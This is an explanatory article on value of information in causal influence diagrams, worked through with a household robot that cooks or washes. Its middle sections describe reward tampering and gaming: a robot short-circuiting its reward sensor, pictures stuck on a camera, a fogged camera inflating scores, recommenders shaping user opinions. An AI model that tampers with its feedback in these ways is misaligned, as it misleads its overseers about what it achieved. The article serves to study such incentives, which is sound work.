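# Value of information about reward when an agent's own actions produce its observations

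## Influence diagrams and the value of an observation

The value of information is how much an observation improves a decision maker's expected result, assuming they make the best use of it. An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that one can use to compute this value. Its nodes represent what the decision maker chooses, is uncertain about and cares about. Its arrows show how these affect one another and which of them the decision maker will know when choosing.

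Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, defined the value of information in 1966. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) date influence diagrams to the mid-1970s and recall that they replaced decision trees, which were awkward to work with and need a separate branch for every value of every variable. The diagrams were partly meant to make communication easier. In *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of their original paper, Howard and Matheson (2005) begin by complaining that mathematical notation serves most people poorly because they have no training in it.

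For most of their history, influence diagrams helped people make hard choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to predict what a machine-learning system trained to maximise some objective will do. Value of information matters there because a system that gains access to a valuable observation will use it, whether or not its designers want it to.

### Nodes, arrows and policies

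A chance node, usually an oval, stands for something uncertain. A decision node, a rectangle, stands for a choice that the agent controls completely. A utility node, often a diamond, holds a number that the agent tries to maximise on average; if a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* illustrates all three with someone who must put down a deposit on an activity before her holiday. The weather and a long-range forecast are chance nodes, the activity is the decision node, and her satisfaction is the utility node.

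An arrow's meaning depends on the node it enters. The arrow from weather to forecast enters a chance node, so the probabilities of the various forecasts depend on the weather. The arrows from weather and activity into satisfaction mean that satisfaction is a function of both. The arrow from forecast to activity enters a decision node, which makes it an information link. It carries no probabilities and means that she will have seen the forecast when she chooses. No arrow runs from weather to activity, so she will not have seen the weather, even though it can affect her choice through the forecast. Shachter warns against reading information links as a list of what the decision "depends upon", since everything in the diagram bears on choosing well.

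The arrows cannot form a loop, and they need not represent causes. Shachter gives the example of a vehicle's fuel tank and its gauge. A diagram with an arrow from tank to gauge can represent exactly the same probabilities as one with an arrow from gauge to tank. Only the first gives the right answer about interventions, because filling the tank moves the needle but moving the needle does not fill the tank. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows into chance and utility nodes also represent causal effects. Everitt and colleagues point out that the basic calculation of value of information does not require this causal reading. Questions about what an agent could bring about by acting do require it.

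A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does for each observation it might make. "Book the beach if the forecast is good, the museum if it is bad" is a policy for the holidaymaker, and so is "book the museum regardless". Once she adopts a policy, only chance events remain undetermined, so the diagram gives a probability for every outcome and therefore an expected utility. The best expected utility of a diagram M, written V(M), is the highest that any policy achieves.

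### The value of information as a subtraction

To find what it is worth to know a variable X before making a decision D, solve the problem with an information link from X to D, solve it again without the link, and subtract:

value of information of X for D = V(M with the link X → D) − V(M without it)

The value of an observation depends on what the agent already observes. In an umbrella problem from *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook treatment, an agent with a weather forecast has an expected utility of 77. Adding a link from the weather to the decision raises expected utility to 91, so perfect knowledge of the weather is worth 14 to an agent that already has the forecast. Decision analysts call such perfect knowledge clairvoyance. It isn't available in practice, but its value is an upper limit on what any forecast or sensor for the same variable could be worth to the agent.

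When utilities are not in dollars, one can convert the solutions with and without the observation into dollars before subtracting. Shachter (1999) cautions in *Efficient Value of Information Computation* that even then the difference only approximates the price a decision maker should pay for the observation.

### A robot that cooks or washes

A household robot has time for one task, cooking or washing. Its owner wants one of them done, and the robot assigns probability 0.6 to her wanting cooking. Doing the wanted task has utility 10, and doing the other has utility 0. The influence diagram has a chance node for the wanted task, a decision node for the task the robot does, and a utility node with an arrow from each of the other two nodes.

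With no information link the robot must do the same thing whatever the owner wants, so it has two policies to choose from. (Tossing a coin between them gives an average of the two, which cannot beat the better one.) With a link from the wanted task to the decision it has four:

| Policy | Owner wants cooking (0.6) | Owner wants washing (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cook | 10 | 0 | 6 |
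| Always wash | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Do the wanted task | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do the other task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting blind, the robot cooks and expects 6. Knowing the wanted task, it expects 10. The information is worth 4.

Dittmer and Jensen (1997), in *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams*, give a formula for a single decision that does not affect the chance variables, and it makes the source of the 4 easier to see. Write w for the wanted task, d for what the robot does and U(d, w) for the pay. When the robot observes w itself, the formula becomes

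value = Σ P(w) · max U(d, w) − max Σ P(w) · U(d, w)

where each sum runs over w and each maximum over d. Both terms contain the same probabilities and the same payments, and only the order of operations differs. In the first term the robot picks the best action for each wanted task and the average comes afterwards, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. In the second the average comes first, and the robot picks the better of 6 and 4. Averaging and maximising do not commute, and the gap between the two orders is the value of information.

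The value can also be calculated from how often the information changes the robot's action. With probability 0.6 the owner wants cooking, and the robot gains nothing because it would have cooked anyway. With probability 0.4 the owner wants washing, and the robot gains 10 by washing instead of cooking, so the expected gain is again 4. If the owner wants cooking with probability p, the value is 10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. It peaks at 5 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0 when the robot is certain what the owner wants.

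Uncertainty alone does not make information valuable, though. If cooking gave a reward of 10 whatever the owner wanted, the robot would be as unsure of her wishes as before, but learning them would have no value because it would cook either way.

### What the subtraction holds fixed

The two problems whose values are subtracted differ by one arrow. The probability that the owner wants cooking is the same in both, and a well-chosen task yields 10 in both. Everitt and colleagues give a formal justification for adding the arrow without changing the functions that determine the other nodes' values. These functions don't need adapting because the arrow enters the decision node, which has no function until the agent picks a policy. Shachter treats this as a practical convenience, since an analyst can solve the problem repeatedly under different assumptions about what the agent sees without assessing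 any new probabilities.

The difference in expected reward with and without an observation no longer equals the value of the information if observing the variable also changes something else. Suppose finding out what the owner wants takes time, and the delay reduces the reward for the right task from 10 to 8. The robot that finds out now expects 8, while the blind robot still expects 6. The difference of 2 combines a gain from knowing with a loss from delay, and the size of each depends on which is counted first. If the knowledge is counted first, it adds 4 and the delay then subtracts 2. If the delay is counted first, it subtracts 1.2 (the blind robot drops from 6 to 4.8) and the knowledge then adds 3.2. A modeller could handle this case by adding the delay to the diagram as a separate penalty for observing, but that is harder to do when observing changes the quantity the agent wanted to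 observe.

### Reading irrelevance from the graph

A modeller needs numbers to compute a value of information, but often has the graph long before the numbers. Sometimes the graph alone shows that an observation is worthless, because the observed variable cannot provide information about anything the agent cares about. This conclusion follows from d-separation. Two variables are d-separated, given what is already known, if every path between them is blocked. A path can follow each arrow in either direction.

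Whether a variable on the path blocks it depends on how the arrows meet there. In Shachter's chain of stock prices, yesterday's price leads to today's, and today's leads to tomorrow's. Once today's price is known, yesterday's adds no information about tomorrow's, so knowing the middle of a chain blocks the path. Knowing a common cause also blocks it. In another of his examples, a visitor at a friend's house starts to sneeze and notices scratches on the furniture. A cat would explain the scratches and set off her allergy. The scratches are evidence of an allergic reaction only because they are evidence of a cat, so once she has seen the cat, they add no further evidence of a reaction.

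A common effect behaves in the opposite way. Either a cold or an allergy could make the visitor sneeze, and the two are independent until she sneezes. If she then rules out the allergy, a cold becomes more likely. An unobserved common effect therefore blocks a path, and observing it, or anything downstream of it, removes the block.

Suppose we add a node to the robot's diagram for when the owner last ate, with an arrow to the wanted task. If the robot already observes the wanted task, that observation blocks the path from her last meal to the robot's reward, so knowing when she ate has no value, whatever numbers we assign in the diagram. Otherwise, the path is open and knowing when she ate might be valuable.

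An observation with an open path to the reward might still be worth nothing. D-separation proves that a variable is irrelevant whatever the probabilities are, but an open path only makes relevance possible. Shachter illustrates this with a prize that depends on two coin spins. If both coins are fair and the player wins when they match, seeing one spin leaves the chance of winning at one half, even though an arrow runs from each spin to the prize. Only seeing both spins reveals whether the player wins.

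### Remembering what came before

The holidaymaker and the robot each made one decision. When a problem has several decisions, the standard assumption is perfect recall (called "no forgetting" in the older literature), which means that at each decision the agent knows all its earlier decisions and everything it had observed before them. Shachter credits the condition to Howard and Matheson. Analysts usually leave the resulting information links out of the diagram to keep it readable, so readers have to infer them.

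The value of an observation depends on what the agent later remembers. Suppose the robot chooses a task in the morning and again in the evening, the owner wants the same task both times, and the robot sees no reward until night. Without knowing which task the owner wants, it expects a total reward of 12. If it learns the wanted task before the morning choice and remembers it, it expects 20, so the information is worth 8. If it forgets everything by the evening, it expects only 10 + 6 = 16, and the information is worth 4. If it forgot what it had seen but remembered what it had done, it could recover the lost 4, because its morning task would reveal what the owner wanted. The recall assumption covers both past observations and past actions.

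Adding a link from an observation to an early decision also means adding links to all the later ones, and the value of an observation depends on when the agent makes it. *The Value of Information and Control* works through a fire alarm problem in which an agent decides whether to check for smoke and then whether to call for help. Knowing whether someone has tampered with the alarm is worth 1.3 if the agent learns it just before deciding whether to call, and 1.7 if the agent learns it before deciding whether to check for smoke, because it can then use the knowledge in both decisions.

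Everitt and colleagues confine their graphical results to diagrams with a single decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the test for value of information to diagrams with several decisions.

### When the observation is of the reward

The cooking example was easy because the owner had made up her mind before the robot did anything. The robot could observe her wish but not change it, and observing it altered only what the robot knew. The robot cannot observe its reward before choosing a task, because the reward of 10 or 0 does not exist until it has chosen.

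A further difficulty is that the robot's evidence about its reward can depend on its own earlier actions. It might learn from the owner's face when she tastes the dinner, or from a score on a screen. It will see no reaction to a dinner it never cooked, and it may find ways to produce a smile or a high score without doing what she wanted. Subtracting one solution from another assumed that a single arrow in the diagram could change while everything else stayed fixed. What is an observation of the agent's reward worth when its actions help determine both the reward and the evidence it sees?

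## Deciding which reward variable the agent might observe

"The robot observes its reward" can mean three things. The robot might see its realised reward, which is how much it has just earned. It might learn its reward function, which is the rule for which tasks earn reward. Or it might receive feedback, such as a score on a screen, that is evidence about either. These become available at different times and can inform different decisions, so a modeller has to choose one before calculating what an observation is worth.

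### A diagram with all three

Take the household robot's two-task day again, on which the owner wants the same task both times. After each task, a camera estimates from her face how satisfied she is, and a screen shows the result as a score. The diagram has seven nodes:

- W, the wanted task, is a chance node with no arrows into it. It settles the reward function by determining which task pays 10.
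- A1, the morning task, is a decision node.
- R1, the morning's realised reward, is a chance node with arrows from W and A1.
- F1, the morning's score, is a chance node with an arrow from R1.
- A2, the evening task, is a decision node with information links from F1 and, by perfect recall, from A1.
- R2, the evening's realised reward, is a chance node with arrows from W and A2.
- The utility node has arrows from R1 and R2 and adds them up.

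The rewards are chance nodes because of a drawing convention. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues do not allow arrows out of utility nodes, and *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes this rule as common in the literature. R1 needs an arrow to the score, so it cannot be the utility node. Other papers by some of the same researchers do draw information links from past rewards to later actions, so it helps to check which convention a diagram follows.

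The owner's wish, W, exists before the robot acts, so it could inform either decision. R1 is not determined until the robot has finished the morning task, so it can inform only A2, and a link from R1 to A1 would create a cycle. R2 comes too late to inform either decision. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, makes the same point about a problem with a single action, where the resulting reward has no value of information even though the agent has a strong incentive to control it.

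The score F1 comes after R1, so it too can inform only A2. Feedback about the reward function can arrive sooner. If the robot could ask the owner at breakfast what she wants, her answer would be a node with an arrow from W and could inform both decisions.

The robot's expected reward depends on when it learns what she wants. If it sees R1 after cooking in the morning, it expects a reward of 6 that morning and then 10, because R1 reveals what she wants. The total of 16 is between the 12 it expects with no evidence and the 20 it expects if it learns W at breakfast.

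### Which variables to separate

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) diagram the main proposals for building safe AI systems and discuss the choices involved. They write that, in general, a directed path should run from one variable to another if and only if intervening on the first could change the second, and that variables that carry evidence about each other should not be d-separated.

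These rules let the modeller merge or split variables. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly sees a state, acts and receives a reward. One node can represent the whole state at each step. If the agent might alter the program that computes its reward, the modeller can split that node in two, one for the program and one for everything else. The finer diagram shows more detail but makes the overall structure harder to see.

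A modeller can sometimes also leave out a variable by averaging over it. Everitt and colleagues keep a node for the human's preferences in their diagram of learning from feedback because those preferences make separate pieces of feedback correlated without one causing another. W has the same role in the robot's diagram. If we deleted it, the only path from R1 to R2 would run through the robot's choice of A2, and the morning's result would not help the robot choose its evening task.

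### How to unroll the variables over time

To model a robot that acts, sees a result and acts again, the modeller gives each variable a separate copy for each time step, which keeps the diagram free of loops. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* mostly shows three steps, an arbitrary number that is enough to make the pattern visible. To study the observation of a realised reward, a modeller needs at least two decisions, because the reward from one decision can only inform a later one.

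Leaving a variable uncopied is an assumption too. A single W for the whole day means that nothing the robot does in the morning changes what the owner wants in the evening. If a large lunch might leave her wanting clean clothes instead of dinner, W needs a morning copy and an evening copy, with an arrow from A1 to the evening one. Morning feedback would then be weaker evidence about the evening, and the robot would be able to influence its own reward function. (Proposals for uninfluenceable learning rule this out.)

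Which information links the agent needs also depends on what it knows at the start. In an ordinary Markov decision process with a known reward function, an optimal agent needs only the current state. Everitt and colleagues call the links from past actions and rewards essential when part of the reward function is hidden, because the agent learns the hidden part from them. The link from F1 to A2 is useful because it helps the robot learn W, and it would be useless if the robot already knew W.

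### A single action or a whole policy

In the robot's diagram, each decision node is one action. A modeller can instead use one decision node for the whole policy and make the actions chance nodes. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) does this because it covers agents whose actions can differ from what their policy specifies, for example when a supervisor overrides them or a motor is damaged. Such an agent controls its policy but does not fully control its actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps a decision node at each step and adds a chance node for the action that actually takes place.

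With a policy node, we can no longer find the value of observing the score by adding an information link to the decision and subtracting the expected utility without that link. The robot chooses its policy before the morning, so R1 is a descendant of the only decision, and a link from R1 to that decision would create a cycle. The robot can still react to the score, because its policy might be to repeat a task that scores 10, but the arrow from F1 now enters a chance node, so it is not an information link. It is simpler to keep the actions as decisions when valuing what the agent learns along the way.

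A policy node suits questions about training. In Langlois and Everitt's diagram, an information link runs from the rule for modifying actions to the policy. The learning algorithm may never observe that rule directly, but it trains on the rule's consequences, so the policy it produces depends on the rule. Similarly, if a robot is trained over many days, today's policy can depend on rewards from earlier days but not on today's rewards.

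The right diagram also depends on the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt diagram the problem that an algorithm in effect solves, which may differ from the problem it is given. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will take the best action afterwards. They show that it converges to a policy that ignores the overrides, so its diagram has no arrow from the override rule to the actions, even though the rule affects the actions in the real environment.

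### A copy of the reward or a measurement

The arrow from R1 to F1 shows that the score depends on the reward, but not how. In the simplest case, the score is an exact copy of the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the environment always generates a reward, but the agent sees only what a monitor passes on. If the monitor is a human supervisor who leaves the room, the agent stops seeing rewards, but its task stays the same.

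The agent's actions can affect whether it sees the reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but incurs a penalty for doing so. It has to press the button to learn where the reward is, but the optimal policy is to walk to the reward with monitoring off and collect it without observing it. Describing that policy requires separate nodes for the reward and the agent's observation of it.

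Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the exact reward or nothing. Without such an assumption, the monitor could return any number, such as a constant 0. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) lists truthfulness among the conditions that guarantee that an agent's reward estimates converge.

A truthful monitor can hide a reward but cannot mislead the agent about it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop the assumption that observed rewards are true. In their model, a corruption function that can vary by state turns the true reward into the observed one. One of their examples is a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and then always observes the maximum reward. Averaging over repeated observations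 would not remove this error, as it would a random one.

They also prove that if rewards can be corrupted in any way, an agent cannot learn the true rewards from the observed ones alone, because every true reward function has a mirror image that produces the same observations under a different corruption. Suppose our robot cooks and the screen shows 10. Either the owner wanted cooking and the screen is right, or she wanted washing and the screen shows the opposite of the truth. If the robot considers a reversed screen as likely as a correct one, seeing the 10 leaves its probability that she wants cooking at 0.6.

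### What a merged node hides

Suppose steam from cooking fogs the camera, and the software gives a score of 10 whenever it cannot detect a face. After washing, the score is accurate. The diagram now needs an arrow from A1 to F1, because the morning task affects the measurement as well as the reward.

The reward R1 and the score F1 need separate nodes because they can differ. When the robot cooks for an owner who wanted washing, the reward is 0 and the score is 10. Suppose a modeller treats the score as the reward, merges the two nodes, fills the merged node with rewards and links it to the evening decision. The model would then show the robot observing its true reward. The table compares two policies. In both, the robot repeats the morning task in the evening after a score of 10 and switches after a score of 0.

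| Policy | Expected reward in the merged diagram | Actual expected reward | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, then follow the score | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Wash, then follow the score | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Washing first is better, although the merged diagram makes cooking first look better. The score after cooking is always 10, so the robot cooks again whatever the owner wants. By washing first, the robot loses 2 in the morning, but it can then learn what she wants from the clear camera and gain 4 in the evening. Only the diagram with separate nodes shows that the robot should choose its morning task partly for the measurement.

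The modeller might instead have filled the merged node with scores. Cooking twice would then appear to earn 20, the maximum. That prediction is correct for a robot trained to maximise its score, but wrong for one that maximises the owner's satisfaction. With separate nodes, the modeller has to decide which of the two quantities has an arrow to the utility node.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates the variables further. It distinguishes the reward the designers intend from the reward the agent observes, and adds a node for how the agent's observations relate to the world. In one example, an agent that should gather diamonds can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera, and the pictures stay there as it moves around. A similar node for the robot's lens would let fog from the morning persist into the evening. The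 paper points out that an ordinary Markov decision process cannot show whether an agent has tampered with its reward function, because it doesn't mark any part of the environment as the reward function.

### Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Two diagrams in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* place the feedback differently. In reward modelling, an agent learns a model of its reward from human feedback, such as demonstrations, numerical ratings or preferences between behaviours. The feedback after the first step, D1, depends on what the agent has done so far and on the human's hidden preferences. The next reward is the model's output after training on D1, so the human's preferences affect rewards only through feedback.

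In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an agent act in a shared environment and try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. In the causal diagram, an arrow runs directly from the person's preferences to the reward. The agent has to infer the reward from the person's actions, which also change the next state. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent never observes a reward and may be unsure how much it has earned even at the end.

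The fogged camera affects the two designs differently. Under reward modelling, the robot cooks in the morning, the camera reports a 10, and a model trained on that report gives the robot 10 for cooking again, even if the owner wanted washing. Under cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a false 10 could mislead the robot about what she wants, but cooking again in the evening would still earn 0 if she wants washing, so the robot would lose reward by trusting the false report.

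### Do the boxes matter more than the arrows?

In an online comment on the paper, Charlie Steiner doubted that such diagrams are very useful. He argued that each box stands for a complicated function, and that we usually learn far more about an AI system from what is inside the boxes than from how they connect. He also objected that people can divide the same system into boxes in different ways, which makes diagrams hard to compare. He gave the example that the paper divides up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning very differently from iterated distillation and amplification, a method that trains a system on answers a person produces with help from weaker systems. He suggested that if readers have to keep consulting the text to understand a diagram, perhaps they should just use the text.

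Everitt agreed that the modeller chooses how much to include in each node, and said that most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes. He attributed the mismatch in Steiner's example to the proposals themselves, since one specifies little more than that the agent somehow infers preferences from actions, while the other describes a fairly detailed training procedure. Drawing them makes this difference noticeable. He valued causal influence diagrams for their precise meaning, which he had found lacking in diagrams of information flow, but did not claim that they are the only diagrams worth using.

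The robot's diagram partly supports Steiner. The arrow from A1 to F1 could mean that the robot can switch the screen off or that it can fog the camera, and we can tell which only by looking at the function inside F1. A missing arrow is more informative, because if no path runs from the robot's actions to the score, the robot can't disturb the score whatever the functions are. So in their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to rule out incentives, but not to prove that an agent has them.

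Even a missing arrow can mislead if the modeller has not said where the functions come from. Kenton and colleagues re-examine a diagram from *Agent Incentives* of a system that recommends content and is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user. The original analysis concluded that the system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But the diagram would look the same if the designers had fitted the model to past clicks. In that case, the way people's opinions respond to recommendations has already shaped the reward, and the system will adapt its behaviour to that response. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical analysis of incentives is reliable only when the functions inside the chance and utility nodes do not depend on one another.

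Adding detail does not necessarily fix a diagram. Kenton and colleagues also consider a system in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor chooses actions based on those predictions. A diagram that includes both parts but treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward. A coarser diagram, with one agent and fewer variables, correctly shows that it is.

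## Testing from the diagram whether an observation can help

For problems with one decision, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use d-separation to give an exact test of whether an observation could help. An observation that fails the test has no value, whatever the probabilities and utilities in the problem. One that passes would have value for some choice of probabilities and utilities, though perhaps not for the modeller's.

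### The test for a single decision

A variable X passes the test for a decision D if it meets three conditions:

1. X does not descend from D. This excludes the reward that the decision itself produces.
2. D has a directed path to a utility node. Otherwise the agent's choice makes no difference to anything it cares about, and no information can improve it.
3. X is d-connected to a utility node that D can affect, given D and everything the agent already observes other than X.

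The test treats the decision D as known because otherwise an information link from the observation X to D would open the path from X through D to the utility, and every observation would pass merely because the agent might react to it. X itself has to stay out of the known variables, because knowing X would block every path that starts there. Everitt and colleagues point out in *Agent Incentives* that an earlier criterion by Nielsen and Jensen, taken literally, treats X as known and so misses useful observations.

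The 2019 paper gives a way to check for d-connection by hand. You mark the decision D and the variables the agent already observes, but leave X unmarked. You then follow the arrows forward from D to a utility node and look for a route from there to X. The route starts against the arrows and can pass only through unmarked nodes. At any unmarked node, it can turn and follow the arrows forward. If it then reaches a marked node, it can turn there and go against the arrows again. X passes the test if such a route exists.

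Suppose the robot has one task to do, and at breakfast the owner answers a question about what she wants. The diagram has an arrow from the wanted task to her answer. To test the answer, we mark the robot's decision, go forward from it to the utility node, go back to the wanted task, and then go forward to the answer. The answer passes because we can reach it. If the robot already knew the wanted task, we would mark that node too, so the route would stop there and the answer would fail.

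Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. The person's physical activity passes the test because it determines the right intake. The step count passes because it is evidence of activity. A walking distance estimated from the step count fails because it cannot add any information beyond the step count.

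### What passing and failing mean

The test is sound, meaning that if X fails it, X has no value under any probabilities and payoffs that fit the diagram. An X that fails carries no information about the utility that the action affects, given what the agent already knows and whichever action it takes. The same action is therefore best for every value of X. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon proved this in 1998.

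The test is also complete, meaning that if X passes, some choice of probabilities and payoffs gives X positive value. No other test could correctly rule out more observations from the arrows alone. Completeness needed its own proof because d-connection shows only that X and the utility might be statistically dependent, and learning X could change the odds of a good result without changing which action is best. Everitt and colleagues note that Nielsen and Jensen overlooked this possibility in their attempted proof.

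For every diagram that passes the test, one can construct a decision problem in which seeing X helps the agent. In the simplest case, the nodes along the path copy the result of a coin toss to X and to the utility node, and the agent receives a utility of 1 if its action matches the coin. Its expected utility is 1 if it sees X and 0.5 if it does not.

Copying does not work if the path runs through a common effect that the agent observes, so the proof instead makes the common effect record whether its two causes match. In the robot example, suppose the owner's answer at breakfast is only "same as yesterday" or "different from yesterday", and that she was equally likely to have wanted either task yesterday, regardless of what she wants today. If the robot knows only her answer or only what she wanted yesterday, it still assigns probability 0.6 to her wanting cooking today. If it knows both,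 it can work out which task she wants, and its expected reward rises from 6 to 10.

Yesterday's wish therefore passes the test only for a robot that hears the answer, and it is worth 4 to that robot. The answer passes even for a robot that knows nothing about yesterday, although with these probabilities it would be worth nothing to that robot.

### Feedback that is right 80% or 60% of the time

Suppose now that the owner names a task at breakfast but sometimes names the wrong one. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting it to cook, and doing the right task gives a reward of 10. The diagram is the same however reliable her answer is, so the answer passes the test in both columns of this table.

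| | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability she wants cooking if she says "cooking" | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Probability she wants cooking if she says "washing" | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Best task if she says "washing" | Wash | Either |
| Expected reward with the answer | 8 | 6 |
| Value of the answer | 2 | 0 |

If the answer is right 80% of the time, the robot should do whatever she says. It then earns 10 with probability 0.8, for an expected reward of 8. Cooking without asking has an expected reward of 6, so the answer is worth 2. If the answer is right only 60% of the time, hearing "washing" lowers the robot's probability that she wants cooking from 0.6 to 0.5. Washing and cooking are then equally good, so the robot loses nothing by ignoring her.

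In general, an answer that is right with probability q is worth

max(6, 10q, 10(1 − q)) − 6

where the three terms are the expected rewards from always cooking, doing what she says and doing the opposite. The value is zero whenever q is between 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.4 the answer becomes valuable again, because she is wrong so often that the robot gains by doing the opposite.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their test can overestimate incentives in this way. They expect the exceptions to be rare because Meek proved in 1995 that almost every choice of probabilities makes d-connected variables dependent. They think his result could probably be adapted to incentives, but the breakfast answer counts against a straightforward adaptation. The answer is independent of what she wants only if it is right exactly half the time, yet it is worthless across a range of accuracies. Small changes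 to the payoffs or to the robot's initial beliefs would shift that range without eliminating it.

Weak signals can be valuable together even when each is worth nothing alone, so a modeller should also be careful about discarding them. Suppose the robot gets two independent answers, each right 60% of the time. If both are "washing", then washing becomes the better choice, with a 0.6 probability of being right. Getting both answers raises the robot's expected reward to 6.48, while either answer alone would leave it at 6.

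### Wanting information and being able to get it

The test applies to both observed and unobserved variables. If the agent already observes X, a pass means that its best action may depend on X. If it doesn't observe X, a pass means that it might do better if it did. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent might then partly infer X from what it does observe, as the calorie system infers physical activity from steps. They suggest it might also find a way to observe X that the model left out, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

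The test can be used to analyse discrimination in university admissions. In this example, two universities see which department each applicant has chosen but not the applicant's gender. One uses the choice to fill each department with the right number of students. The other uses it as a proxy for gender because it secretly wants to skew the student population. Gender fails the test for the first university because it gives no further useful information once the department choice is known. It passes for the second because that university's objective depends directly on gender.

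However, an agent may have no way to get information it would value. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. Knowing the altitude would help the pilot fly, so altitude passes the test. But the pilot's actions cannot depend on altitude, because nothing in the cockpit displays it. The paper concludes that value of information overstates the incentives that shape an agent's actual behaviour.

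*Agent Incentives* proposes a different concept, the response incentive. An agent has a response incentive on X if every optimal policy would make it act differently under some intervention on X, meaning a change that sets X directly and leaves everything that does not depend on X as it was. The paper also gives a graphical test, which starts by removing every information link that fails the value-of-information test. If no directed path from X to the decision remains, there cannot be a response incentive on X. If a path does remain, some choice of numbers for the diagram produces a response incentive.

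A working altimeter provides such a path, from the altitude to the reading to the pilot's decision. If the altimeter breaks, the diagram loses the arrow from the altitude to the reading. The pilot then has no response incentive on altitude but would still value knowing it.

Four versions of the robot show how the two concepts differ:

| What the robot observes | Variable | Could knowing it help? | Could there be a response incentive? |
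|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wanted task | Yes, by 4 | No |
| An answer that is right 80% of the time | Wanted task | Yes, by 2 | Yes |
| The wanted task itself | Owner's last meal | No | Yes |
| A pile of dirty dishes | Wanted task | Yes | No |

Observing the owner's last meal doesn't help a robot that already sees which task the owner wants. The meal can still have a response incentive, because changing it could change what the owner wants and therefore what the robot does.

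In the last row, we assume that dirty dishes make her more likely to want washing, so the arrow runs from the dishes to the wanted task. The robot uses the dishes it sees to predict what she wants. If she changed her mind while the dishes stayed the same, the robot would act the same way. The direction of the arrows matters here because the dishes are evidence of what she wants, but her wish does not affect them.

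Everitt and colleagues describe a grade predictor that sees which high school an applicant attended. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades. Race has no value of information for the predictor, because knowing it would not improve a prediction that already uses the school. There can still be a response incentive on race, since changing an applicant's race could change the school and therefore the prediction. If the designers hide the school, the predictor cannot respond to race, but race now has value of information because the predictor would use it if given access. Everitt and colleagues also note that a response incentive can be desirable, for example when designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button.

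A path from a variable to the decision shows only that a response incentive on that variable is possible. When the owner's answer is right 60% of the time, the diagram contains a path from her preferred task to the decision, but always cooking is still an optimal policy, so the robot has no response incentive on her preferred task.

### Several decisions

When a diagram has more than one decision, a modeller has to consider how later decisions use what earlier ones produced. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, by van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, extends the test to diagrams in which the agent remembers enough. The paper draws every information link explicitly instead of assuming perfect recall, so an agent remembers something at a later decision only if the diagram has an arrow for it.

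A diagram is soluble if the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. To check this, we add a new parent to every decision to represent the rule the agent uses there. The diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that, at each one, the rules for earlier decisions are d-separated from the utilities that decision affects, given the decision and its observations. Perfect recall guarantees solubility, but a diagram can also be soluble when the agent forgets irrelevant things.

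The diagram of the robot's two-task day is soluble if in the evening the robot knows its morning task, A1, and the morning's score, F1. If the score was 10, it should do A1 again. If it forgot A1, then after a score of 10 it should cook if its plan was to cook in the morning, and wash if its plan was to wash. The best evening rule would then depend on the morning rule, so the diagram would no longer be soluble.

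Before running the test, we should give the morning and evening rewards separate utility nodes, U1 and U2. A single node for their sum would descend from the evening task, A2, because A2 affects part of the sum. F1 would then pass the test just by being evidence about the morning reward, which the robot has already earned. With separate nodes, F1 passes only if it is evidence about the evening reward.

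The test for several decisions removes useless links one at a time. A link from X to a decision is useless if X fails the single-decision test for that decision. Removing one link can make another useless, so the modeller repeats the process until no useless links remain. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved that the removed links have no value and that the order of removal doesn't affect the final diagram.

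Suppose the robot also notices whether the newspaper has arrived and remembers this in the evening. The newspaper has nothing to do with what the owner wants. The removal goes as follows:

| Link tested | Open path to a relevant utility | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper → A1 | Newspaper → A2 → R2 → U2 | Keep for now |
| Newspaper → A2 | None | Remove |
| Newspaper → A1, again | None | Remove |
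| F1 → A2 | F1 ← R1 ← W → R2 → U2 | Keep |

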